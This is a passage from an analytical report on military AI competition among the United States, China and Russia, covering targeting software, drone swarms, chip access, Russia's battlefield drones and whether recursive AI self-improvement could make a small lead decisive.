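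China publishes no budget for military AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated from 2020 purchasing records that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The figure leaves out secret contracts and is now six years old. The PLA has probably increased its spending a good deal since then, but no one outside China knows by how much.

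### What each side has in service

The most important American system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. It now shows satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and an analyst accepts or rejects each one. The system then suggests a nearby weapon, a commander approves the attack, and Maven passes the order to the unit that will fire. The main contractor is the software company Palantir. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on the company's Maven contract from $480 million to about $1.3 billion.

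Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (CSET, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. In exercises, about 20 people using the system did targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to reach 1,000 battlefield decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

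People need some of that time to correct the software. Soldiers told Bloomberg in 2024 that they could identify a tank correctly about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and below 30 per cent in snow. The software has probably improved since, but at 60 per cent, a list of 100 suggested tanks would include about 40 mistakes, and a tired analyst with 72 seconds for each might miss some. Maven does save staff, but part of the saving may come from less careful checking.

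Military staff also use chatbots for paperwork, summaries and planning. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal service that offered a version of Google's Gemini. Soon afterwards, DefenseScoop (2025) reported plans to add tools that draw on posts from X, Elon Musk's social network. A Pentagon official quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) said the department had recently integrated a new Gemini model four days after its commercial release.

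American autonomous weapons have progressed more slowly. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field "multiple thousands" of them within two years under its Replicator programme, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. In a 2025 test off California, one drone boat stalled because of a software fault and another ran into it, Reuters reported. Tests of aircraft went better. An AI pilot flew an F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot in 2023, and two prototype drones designed to accompany fighters made their first flights in 2025.

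Chinese forces have a similar range of projects. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon found that in 2024 Beijing kept investing in AI for uncrewed vehicles, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. The most detailed public account for 2026 is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to examine how the economic relationship with China affects American security.

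According to a summary by the Syrian state news agency SANA, the commission found that PLA troops practised operating crewed and uncrewed systems together in this year's exercises, and used AI to recognise targets and assign weapons to them. Commanders also tried software that helps them make decisions. The commission said that during the year China had also shown autonomous underwater vehicles, a drone swarm called Atlas and a large drone carrier called Jiutian.

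China's Atlas system launches small fixed-wing drones from trucks. Chinese state television said in March that one truck can launch 48 drones about three seconds apart, which would take under two and a half minutes, and that one command vehicle can control 96. In the test it broadcast, the drones picked out the right target from several similar ones. The makers chose the targets and the conditions, so the test is weak evidence of how Atlas would cope with jamming or an enemy who hides and moves.

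Jiutian, a jet-powered Chinese drone with a 25-metre wingspan, first flew in December 2025. Its manufacturer says it can carry six tonnes and fly 7,000 kilometres. It is designed to release smaller drones in flight, so it could carry short-range drones across the Taiwan Strait. But it is large and slow, which would make it an easy target for Taiwanese or American air defences unless Chinese fighters had already cleared the way.

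Smaller swarms are less novel. The first patent application that ISW links to Chinese military swarming dates from 2009, and ISW says the PLA has since tested several platforms that "claim to use AI" to coordinate their drones. ISW's caution about that claim is sensible, because a swarm can follow pre-programmed routes without any machine learning, as drones do in a light show.

The table gives the strongest public evidence for the main systems on each side.

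| System | Country | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maven targeting software | United States | War with Iran, 2026 |
| LUCAS one-way attack drone | United States | War with Iran, 2026 |
| AI-piloted F-16 | United States | Mock dogfights with a human pilot, 2023 |
| Drones that accompany fighters | United States | Test flights since 2025 |
| AI target recognition and fire allocation | China | Exercises, 2026 |
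| Atlas drone swarm | China | Test shown on state television, 2026 |
| Jiutian drone carrier | China | First flight, December 2025 |
| DeepSeek for military planning | China | Tenders and researchers' claims, 2025 |

The last row comes from an October 2025 Reuters investigation, which found dozens of PLA tenders mentioning DeepSeek's models. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Nobody outside the team has checked whether the assessments were any good. Open-weight models like DeepSeek's suit an army because it can run them on its own computers without sending secrets to a company.

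### American forces at war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, confirmed that his staff used AI to sift through large amounts of data, and said people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. Press reports said the staff used Maven with Anthropic's Claude built into it. Claude was reportedly also used in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

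It is hard to judge how much difference the software made. American planners had studied Iran for decades, and their aircraft faced air defences that earlier Israeli and American attacks had damaged. Without AI they might have struck fewer targets on the first day, but they would still have had air superiority. Fighting China would be a harder test, because the PLA could jam communications, attack satellites and shoot down many of the drones that supply Maven with pictures.

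The war also showed how much targeting depends on accurate records. A strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 160 people, according to Iranian authorities. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to out-of-date target data. There is no public evidence that AI selected the school. But a system that works through target lists faster will also reach the errors in them sooner, leaving people less time to notice them.

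Because American forces found targets quickly, they also used up weapons quickly. The Washington Post reported that they fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in about four weeks, while the Pentagon had recently been buying fewer than 200 a year. Cheap drones may ease that shortage. One is LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000 and copies Iran's Shahed. American forces first used it against Iran.

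China has no comparable experience. Its last war was an invasion of Vietnam in 1979, followed by border clashes in the 1980s. Foreign buyers have used Chinese drones in combat, including in Libya, but those are remotely piloted aircraft, not swarms. The PLA can also study how Russian drones perform in Ukraine, which the commission thinks may help China improve its equipment. However, this does not show how Chinese officers will behave when communications fail.

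### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American forces depend on private companies for their best AI, and those companies can refuse terms they dislike. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's Claude became the first of these companies' models to run on classified networks. Anthropic prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule conflicted with both prohibitions.

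The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a company able to veto lawful uses might withdraw its software in the middle of a war. Anthropic replied that its models were not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that the law had not caught up with AI. For instance, American agencies can legally buy commercial records of people's movements, which AI could combine into detailed files on millions of citizens. The dispute was partly about trust, since the Pentagon said it had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic wanted to rule out.

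Anthropic did not give way by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The bombing of Iran started the next morning. Adam Segal, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon punished Anthropic even as Claude was supporting operations in Iran. He sees the label as an apparent attempt to intimidate other technology companies.

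Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures later that month, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation that rested on a different law.

According to ChinaTechNews, the Air Force ordered many of the largest military contractors in mid-July to remove Anthropic products from all software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Those that failed to comply risked losing all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month, the Air Force told the contractors they could disregard the order for the time being.

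The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos they would find it far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into heavily protected foreign networks. One recently departed senior official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". That official had an interest in defending the programme, but the NSA's continued use of Mythos despite the blacklisting supports the claim.

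The episode shows that being a few months ahead already has military value in hacking. A better model can find flaws that an older one misses, and whoever finds a flaw first can use it or repair it. By contrast, a newer model does not make a missile fly further, and Maven's image recognition would still work with last year's software. ChinaTechNews reports that China may be only months away from its own cheaper equivalent of the new model, which could strengthen the campaigns in which Chinese hackers entered American power, water and communications networks.

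China's government is unlikely to face a public refusal like Anthropic's. Segal considers the Communist Party's stable relationship with Chinese technology companies a competitive advantage. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Party directs companies and universities to share useful technology with the PLA. But their compliance may not produce good weapons, and companies that work openly for the PLA risk American sanctions and the loss of foreign customers.

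### The PLA's shortage of chips

Purchasing records show the PLA's needs better than parades do, because its units write tenders to obtain equipment, not to impress foreigners. In April 2026 CSET concluded from such records that the PLA was actively seeking advanced Nvidia chips, an assessment the commission used in its November report. In *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) lists the models that PLA-linked units sought between 2019 and 2025, including the A100, H100, H800 and H200. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions, recently bought H200s and rented more computing power.

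According to the records, the units wanted the chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. A headline such as AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) is therefore a little misleading. Drones and missiles carry small chips that Chinese factories can make. Nvidia's large processors go into data centres, where they could train a weapon's software but could also model a warhead or test a network for weaknesses.

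The tender records show what buyers wanted, but they don't confirm that anything was delivered. Some predate the October 2022 export controls, although Chinese military customers already faced restrictions by then. In January 2024, Reuters reviewed earlier tenders and found universities and military units buying Nvidia chips one or a few at a time, far too few to train a large language model.

The PLA's shortage is probably less severe than the commission's account suggests. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The government could reserve one per cent of them for military use, which would be 20,000, many times the quantities in the tenders that Reuters reviewed. This would slow down Chinese companies, but the government could do it if it considered the need urgent. The tenders may mean only that military researchers, like civilian ones, prefer Nvidia's software.

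### Data, officers and purges

According to SANA's summary, Chinese military researchers regard the lack of realistic and varied data as an obstacle to teaching uncrewed systems to perceive and recognise things. A model trained on clear pictures of tanks on a Chinese training ground may fail to recognise tanks under camouflage nets in the rain. American forces have collected images from decades of operations, but mostly in deserts and against weak opponents, so their records may be less useful around Taiwan.

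Sam Bresnick (2024) reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles for CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* and found that Chinese defence specialists worried about poor data collection, incompatible networks, weak testing and AI systems that an enemy could deceive. Many thought the PLA had not yet finished the earlier task of connecting its forces. Some also feared that commanders would trust AI too much or too little. These writers may have exaggerated the problems to win research money, but their complaints agree in considerable detail.

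Chinese leaders are also unhappy with their own officers. Official military publications refer to "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. They also warn of a "peace disease", or complacency in a force that has not fought for decades. Critics inside the PLA describe scripted exercises in which the side representing China is expected to win.

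Software that recommends decisions would appeal to leaders who distrust their officers' judgement. It could help an inexperienced staff plan faster, but an officer who can't judge a situation will struggle to notice when the software is wrong about it. Jamming would also be most intense in a real war, and could cut junior commanders off from both the software and their superiors.

Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign has removed many of the people who would run such a system. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two generals who ranked directly below Xi on the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. In January 2026 investigators turned to the other, Zhang Youxia, and to Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Zhang and Liu had both fought on the Vietnamese border, so the PLA lost two of its very few senior commanders with combat experience. In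 April an American general quoted in The Washington Times (2026) said the purge had reached both national-level leaders and operational commanders.

SIPRI found that the arms revenue of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10 per cent in 2024, while arms revenue rose for companies in most other countries. It linked the fall to corruption investigations that postponed or cancelled contracts. Arms revenue at Norinco, which makes tanks and ground robots, fell by 31 per cent. Orders may have recovered since then. The US general said that the military build-up had continued despite the purge.

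The commission similarly found that authority over the armed forces was more concentrated than at any time since Mao Zedong, and that the PLA was still advancing steadily towards being ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, according to *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* by Bill Gertz, an American defence reporter. Both findings could be true, because factories can keep building ships while headquarters lose experienced staff. The purges probably do more damage to the PLA's ability to coordinate a complicated operation than to its supply of equipment, and intelligentized warfare depends most on coordination.

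### American sources and their interests

Most English-language evidence about the PLA comes from institutions that benefit when readers take the threat seriously. The Pentagon writes its annual report on China for Congress, which sets its budget. In the opening of the latest edition, which Small Wars Journal appears to reprint, the department commits to "bolstering deterrence in the Indo-Pacific". The consultancy that calculated China's equipment spending advises on defence, and the commission was set up to look for security risks in trade with China.

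The commission's wording can be stronger than its evidence. In 2025 it described the PLA as "capable of fighting and winning a war against the United States", according to Fox News' *China military reaches 'war footing' with new missile silos* (2025). It also cited a new Chinese electronic warfare system that could supposedly suppress American radar as far away as Guam and Alaska. No outsider has tested that claim, and the PLA cannot know in advance that it would win a modern war because it has never fought one.

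The commission's finding on chips also serves the American case for keeping and tightening export restrictions, because it suggests that the PLA badly needs American chips and cannot get enough of them. The commission attributed the gap in computing power mainly to those restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The purchasing records are still good evidence that PLA units want the chips, because Chinese buyers wrote the records for their own purposes.

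American officials sometimes choose the less alarming interpretation of China's intentions. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had "tested essential components" of options for invading Taiwan in its 2024 exercises, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Three months later the US intelligence agencies assessed that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. Both assessments can be true, because an army can prepare for a war that its leaders have not decided to start.

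Chinese military activity in the western Pacific rose sharply in October and November 2026. Yang (2026) corrected the press coverage in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, concluding that the PLA had probably carried out several overlapping operations rather than one huge coordinated exercise. The distinction matters for AI because a single operation on that scale would have been much stronger evidence that the PLA's command systems work.

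Chinese sources have reasons to exaggerate. State television shows drone swarms partly to frighten Taiwan and impress the Chinese public, manufacturers want export orders, and PLA researchers may publish remarkable results to please their superiors. But the PLA may also have capable systems that it has never displayed. The public record is strong evidence of what American forces have used in war, but much weaker evidence of how Chinese systems would perform in their first war.

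## Can Russia keep up, and does it need to?

Russia's AI models are about a year behind America's, according to Herman Gref, who heads Sber, the state-controlled bank that is also Russia's main AI developer. In September 2026 he said that Russian models trailed Chinese ones by about half a year and that Chinese models trailed American ones by about the same, the Russian news site Life.ru reported. He blamed a shortage of computing power and thought the gap might persist. Russia has done much better at putting simple AI into cheap weapons, and its nuclear forces let it resist a dominant power without any AI.

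### Sber, Yandex and the Chinese models

Gref's estimate may be generous to his own company. Sber released GigaChat 4 in November 2026, and ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* lists Sber's scores for it. The model tied with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on general tasks, at 87 points, and beat Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 by 86 to 82 in Russian conversation. V4.1 Flash was on the market by early October, so a real tie would put Russia about two months behind China, a much smaller gap than Gref claimed in September. But Sber ran the comparison itself, and included four Chinese models and a French one but no American model and no Kimi K3. In its press release, which NewsX carried as *Sber unveils next generation of GigaChat 4, models capable of operating autonomously*, Sber acknowledges that leading foreign models could already carry out long tasks as GigaChat 4 now can. Sber has published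 the model under an open licence, so outsiders can check its scores.

Russia seems to have gained ground. GigaChat MAX, an older Sber model, scored 80 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In January 2025, Forsal.pl's *Rosyjska odpowiedź na ChatGPT* judged from that score that American models were a year ahead, but GPT-4 had scored 86 per cent in March 2023, so the lag was nearer two years. Sber also avoided the strongest rivals then, comparing GigaChat MAX with open models such as Meta's Llama.

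Yandex, Russia's largest search company, is the other main developer. In July 2026 Gref told the upper house of parliament that only Sber had models entirely its own, and that Yandex's were Alibaba's Qwen with extra training. According to the Russian technology site vc.ru, Yandex called this untrue and said it controlled the full development process. Neither company is a neutral source, because they compete for the same state customers.

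Starting from a Chinese model saves a great deal of compute, but Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's generative AI division, argued against it in an interview summarised by CNews, a Russian technology outlet. He said that adapting someone else's model can damage the knowledge from its original training, and that foreign developers might stop releasing new versions. If that happened, a Russian company that depended on a Chinese model such as Qwen could keep using the weights it had already downloaded but would miss every later improvement.

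Russian models' one clear strength is their knowledge of Russia. In early 2026 they held the top six places on Slava, a benchmark of 14,000 questions about the country's history, society and geography. American and Chinese models had been in the top three in November 2024. These figures come from a study by the AI institute of ITMO University in St Petersburg, which CNews reported in November. The study's experts warn against training on Russian text alone, because the Russian-language internet is 10 to 20 times smaller than the world's. They suggest that Russian text make up 5 to 30 per cent of the training data.

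The government nearly ignored that advice. A draft law from March 2026 would have required developers to train "sovereign" models only on data of Russian origin. According to Ukraina.ru, a Russian state media site, large companies objected that nobody could build a full language model that way, and officials softened the rules.

### Little compute and less money

Russia's strategy does not try to compete at the frontier of AI. The most detailed recent account is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It finds that the national AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and concentrates on applying what others invent. Russian developers adapt Llama, France's Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use.

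The strategy's targets are small by American or Chinese standards. Russia wants to raise its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second, by 2030. That would take about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the precision AI developers normally use, or up to 30,000 at the higher precision used in supercomputer rankings. Alibaba already has the equivalent of 130,000 H100s at a single site. The target may not count some of the chips that Sber and Yandex own, and some chips reach Russia indirectly. Bondar cites 2024 reporting that Indian companies had shipped Russia servers containing $300 million of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be 10,000 chips.

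Ukraina.ru puts federal spending on AI at 70 billion roubles under a national project running from 2025 to 2030. That is about $900 million, roughly what American private investors put into AI each day in 2025. The Russian government hopes companies will be investing $11 billion a year by 2030, which is still less than private investors put into Chinese AI in 2025, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

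Sanctions have restricted Russia's access to chips since 2014, and Bondar says the 2022 invasion of Ukraine sped up the departure of specialists and foreign technology companies. The government wants universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. More graduates will help only if they stay, and those who want to train large models have little reason to stay in a country with so few chips.

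Putin now plays down the importance of leading in AI. On 26 November 2026 he told Sber's annual AI conference that the situation had "truly changed" since he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. Having the latest AI, he said, no longer guarantees technological superiority. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread in All* (2026) reports that he also warned that giant computing centres might never pay for themselves and that banks lending to them were taking a risk. This is a convenient view for the leader of a country that cannot afford such centres. But he still called for domestic models, new data centres and nuclear plants to power them, so that no foreigner could press a "button" and switch Russia off.

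### Drones that finish the attack

Russia's most useful military AI solves a narrow problem. Pilots steer small attack drones by radio, and defenders jam the signal, often in the last seconds when the drone is low and close. Machine vision, software that interprets camera images, lets the drone keep following a target the pilot has already chosen, without having to recognize what the target is.

Bondar compares four Russian systems, and the least ambitious software has had the widest use.

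| Drone | What the software does | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Orion, a large reconnaissance drone | Helps the operator interpret images | Ukraine has shot down many; its maker was near bankruptcy by August 2025 |
| Lancet, an attack drone costing about $50,000 | Refines the final approach | About 400 launches in September 2025 |
| Molniya, an attack drone that first cost about $300 | Holds a chosen target if the link fails | About 2,200 launches of one version that month |
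| V2U, a small attack drone | Probably searches for and selects targets itself | In combat since at least spring 2025; numbers unknown |

Volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages from foam and plywood. Once the design worked at the front, the state paid to mass-produce it. A version with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. Even at that price, the 2,200 Molniyas launched in September 2025 would have cost $11 million, compared with $20 million for the 400 Lancets.

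The V2U drone matters most for the future. Bondar concludes that it is likely the first fully autonomous system Russia has used in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took apart V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 found a small Nvidia computer able to run image-recognition software, but no modem or other means for an operator to control the drones. Bondar also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled a group of vehicles and civilians, and then struck.

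The missing modems are the stronger evidence of autonomy. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still carried modems, so an operator may have had some contact with the drones in the May attack. Ukrainian intelligence did much of the technical work and has a reason to stress the danger. Still, a drone with no radio must either follow a fixed plan or make its own choices, and Ukrainian observers report that V2Us react to losses and regroup. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian military technology at the American research organisation CNA, wrote in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* that outsiders often struggled to tell whether Russia was using AI in combat. The V2U has made it much easier to believe that Russia is doing so.

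Russian claims need the same care. ZALA, which makes the Lancet, publicised a strike on a fast Ukrainian sea drone as proof of the Lancet's guidance. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

### Foreign chips in Russian weapons

Bondar examined 705 AI-capable processors, memory chips and sensors that Ukrainian intelligence had catalogued from Russian drones. American companies made 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the total.

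Those percentages understate Russia's dependence on China because they classify parts by where the manufacturer has its headquarters, not by who sold them to Russia. Direct Western exports fell sharply after 2022 while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose, and Bondar calls China the main channel for the chips. China also makes the motors and batteries in the V2U. The catalogue counts types of part, not how many drones carry each one.

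Most of the chips in Russia's drones are ordinary commercial ones, which is why sanctions have not stopped them. The chips that train large models are far scarcer and easier to track. Russia can therefore put AI into tens of thousands of drones even though it cannot train a frontier model.

### Battlefield software, Rubicon and Ukraine's reply

A senior officer in Russia's drone branch says drones now carry out up to 80 per cent of the army's fire missions and hit about 300 targets a day. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which quotes him, describes a widely used system called Glaz/Groza. A drone pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software sends its position to the artillery and calculates how to aim. This has cut the time from finding a target to hitting it from hours to minutes. Most of that gain comes from ordinary arithmetic and faster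 messages, with little AI involved.

Russia built much of this software in a hurry. Its troops had relied on a hikers' map app until someone circulated a copy containing spyware. They had also relied on Discord, a chat service for gamers, which the Russian government banned in 2024. In early 2025, Russian military scholars admitted that Russia was one and a half to two years behind Delta, Ukraine's battlefield system.

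In August 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies to spread good methods faster. *Inside Rubicon* (2026), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, ranks it among the Russian military's most important developments of 2024 and 2025. According to Babel's Ukrainian version of the analysis, Rubicon's members earn about as much as special forces, get equipment directly from manufacturers and quickly tell them what fails. They hunt Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles, and train other Russian units. In 2025 Rubicon became the core of a new branch of the armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces.

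Russia's drone branch is growing quickly. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's equivalent, said that Russia had 86,000 drone personnel at the start of 2026 and 114,000 by 1 May, and wanted 168,000 by the end of the year (Kyiv Independent, *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*, 2026). That is about 7,000 more a month, enough to reach the target if it continued. A larger enemy helps Brovdi ask for money, but he also mocked the expansion, saying that Russia could not command such a force centrally and that officials would steal part of the budget. He still expected more drones at the front.

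Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit, seems to have lost quality as it grew. Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*, published in mid-2026, describes an army trying to replicate an elite unit through central command just as the zone where drones make movement deadly was widening to 25 kilometres from the front. A force of 168,000 cannot be as selective as an elite unit that chooses the best pilots from the rest of the army.

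Ukraine has responded in three ways. In February 2026 its defence minister persuaded Elon Musk to disable the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using. The most advanced Molniya had reportedly relied on Starlink, and Russian commanders had used it to talk to their drone teams. Over the spring and summer, Ukraine greatly increased its drone strikes on supplies and bases between 35 and 300 kilometres behind the front. It also attacked Rubicon itself. In September Russia withdrew Rubicon units from northern Donetsk after heavy losses, and on 7 November Ukraine struck a Rubicon base 107 kilometres behind the front, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory* (2026). Ukraine says that strike killed instructors, whom Russia will find harder to replace than drones.

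Rubicon was still fighting in November, when it downed more than 4,500 Ukrainian drones, about 150 a day, according to RT's *Бойцы «Рубикона» сбили более 4500 вражеских БПЛА за ноябрь* (2026). RT is a state broadcaster and cited its own war correspondent, so the number may be inflated.

### What the war teaches, and who learns it

Russia's large war against a capable enemy gives it continuous feedback that neither the United States nor China can buy. Engineers learn from every strike whether a drone got through the jamming. Private schools teach new pilots the latest methods, sometimes faster than the army does, and factories change their designs within weeks. In CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, Bondar says that wartime AI capability "cannot be built, can only be grown". American forces used AI against Iran for weeks and mostly had control of the air, while China's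 armed forces have only exercises to learn from.

The value of the data is easy to overstate. Russia began collecting drone video systematically only in mid-2025, so most of the war's earlier footage may be hard to use for training. If drones do hit 300 targets a day, a year of strikes would give about 110,000 examples, each linked to an individual pilot. These would be valuable for teaching software to recognise Ukrainian vehicles in fields and villages, but much less useful in a naval war around Taiwan. Ukraine has comparable experience and is friendlier to Washington than to Moscow.

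Ruzic's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026) argues that shortages push America's adversaries towards more lethal choices than America's own well-funded procurement produces. Russia's cheap Molniya drone supports this, but the wider war supports it less, because Russia is losing ground in the contest it has had the most practice at. CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* (2026) puts Russian casualties at 1.4 million by mid-2026 and reports mounting setbacks. Shortages did help Russia make cheap drones, but Ukraine also faced shortages and usually innovated first.

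There is little public evidence of what China learns. Russian and Chinese officials said in February 2024 that they had discussed the military use of AI, and Russia's state arms group Rostec has sent engineering students to China for training in AI and robotics. Most known transfers of technology and training go from China to Russia. China can learn a good deal without Moscow's help, from public footage and from how the Chinese parts used by both sides perform. The most transferable lessons are probably practical, such as how quickly jamming makes a drone obsolete and how many drones a war uses up.

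China may find Russian ways of working harder to copy than equipment. CSIS finds that Russia easily absorbs Chinese components and Iranian drone designs but struggles to use targeting data from China because of language, training and incompatible systems. Chinese officers trying to copy Rubicon would face similar obstacles, since much of its effectiveness depends on how its crews work with the units around them.

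### A country that can refuse

Russia cannot dominate the world through AI, but it may be able to stop anyone else from doing so. No state would have a decisive strategic advantage unless it could make Russia obey. Russia has more nuclear warheads than any other country, and it can refuse as long as enough of them would survive a first strike. It can refuse without having a competitive chatbot, provided AI does not make its nuclear forces vulnerable.

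Russia's nuclear warheads do not prevent another country from becoming dominant, and they did not stop the United States in the 1990s. A country with a large lead in AI could become much richer and better armed than Russia, as the United States was then, and win most disputes short of war.

If the United States leads in AI, Russia's alignment with China adds to American difficulties, because US forces have to plan for Europe as well as the Pacific. In *The Next Russia Threat*, Kofman (2026) expects Russia to remain the main danger in Europe for years, even if it loses in Ukraine and despite its stagnant economy and ageing population.

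Russia can also disrupt a stronger military. Chatham House (2021), the London institute, found that Russian strategists gave high priority to destroying an enemy's command and communications, using cyberattacks and information campaigns alongside conventional weapons. This suits a weaker power, since an army that depends on AI also depends on networks. Russia can arm other countries too. Iran first supplied it with Shahed attack drones, Russia learned to make and improve them, and in 2026 Iran reportedly fired a Russian-made one at the United Arab Emirates. Arming others could make the leading power's wars more expensive, but it could not by itself close a large gap in military power.

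The main objection is that Russia is becoming dependent on China. It gets chips mainly through China, builds some of its software on Chinese models, and uses Chinese data to help find targets. Beijing could slow Russia's drone production by enforcing export rules it now applies loosely. Russia has other sources, including India, but Indian companies also risk American sanctions. Bondar calls the relationship asymmetric. The two governments also disagree about autonomous weapons, which China says it wants to limit and Russia mostly does not.

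Countries that depend on a more powerful neighbor have not always obeyed it. North Korea relies on China for almost all its trade, yet it tested its most powerful nuclear weapon in September 2017, weeks after China had voted for new United Nations sanctions against it and on the day Xi Jinping opened a summit he was hosting. Russia depends on China far less than North Korea does and has a much larger arsenal. China could damage Russia's economy and its war effort in Ukraine, but it would struggle to make Moscow disarm or accept orders on matters it considered vital.

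Russia's dependence on China affects whom it is likely to oppose. Russia would have strong reason to help China resist if the United States were pulling ahead. If China were pulling ahead, Russia would have to oppose its main supplier, and it might prefer a comfortable place as the junior partner. Russia is therefore a firmer obstacle to American dominance than to Chinese dominance, although its nuclear warheads would give it the means to resist either.

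## Can a small lead in AI grow into a decisive one?

A small lead in AI could become decisive if AI systems did most AI research and the leading country kept the results to itself. Neither condition held in late 2026. AI was making researchers more productive, but by the best available estimate the effect was about 60 per cent of what would be needed for AI progress to keep accelerating on its own, and rivals were still copying advances within months. A lead could also widen without that acceleration if profits from AI paid for more chips, which then brought in more profits. That route is slower and gives a rival more chances to interrupt it.

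### How an intelligence explosion would widen a lead

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and he was sure that an intelligence explosion would follow. By this argument, if an American laboratory's AI systems became good enough to do its research, they would design a better system, which would do the next round of research faster. A Chinese laboratory six months behind would reach the same point six months later, but by then the American one would have been through several more rounds.

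If AI progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months can become a much larger lead in capability. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a six-month lead equals seven or eight points. If progress were ten times faster, it would equal 75 points, about three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Believers in the dominance doctrine expect a small lead in AI to grow into economic and then military superiority. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct this reasoning to criticise it, and they doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers completely. If it couldn't, the other countries might catch up in time.

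Good was too confident about the first step. Even if AI systems did all the research, each improvement might be harder to find than the last. This has usually happened in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research.

### Is AI speeding up AI research enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for progress to keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Cunningham works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and most of his co-authors are academic economists. The paper concludes that this self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

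Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much an improvement in AI software speeds up further AI research. If developers double the efficiency of their software, they need half as much computation to train a model of a given ability. With the same chips, they can then train a model that scores about 4.5 points higher on the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point has recently made AI research about 9 per cent more productive, so a gain of 4.5 points raises productivity by about half.

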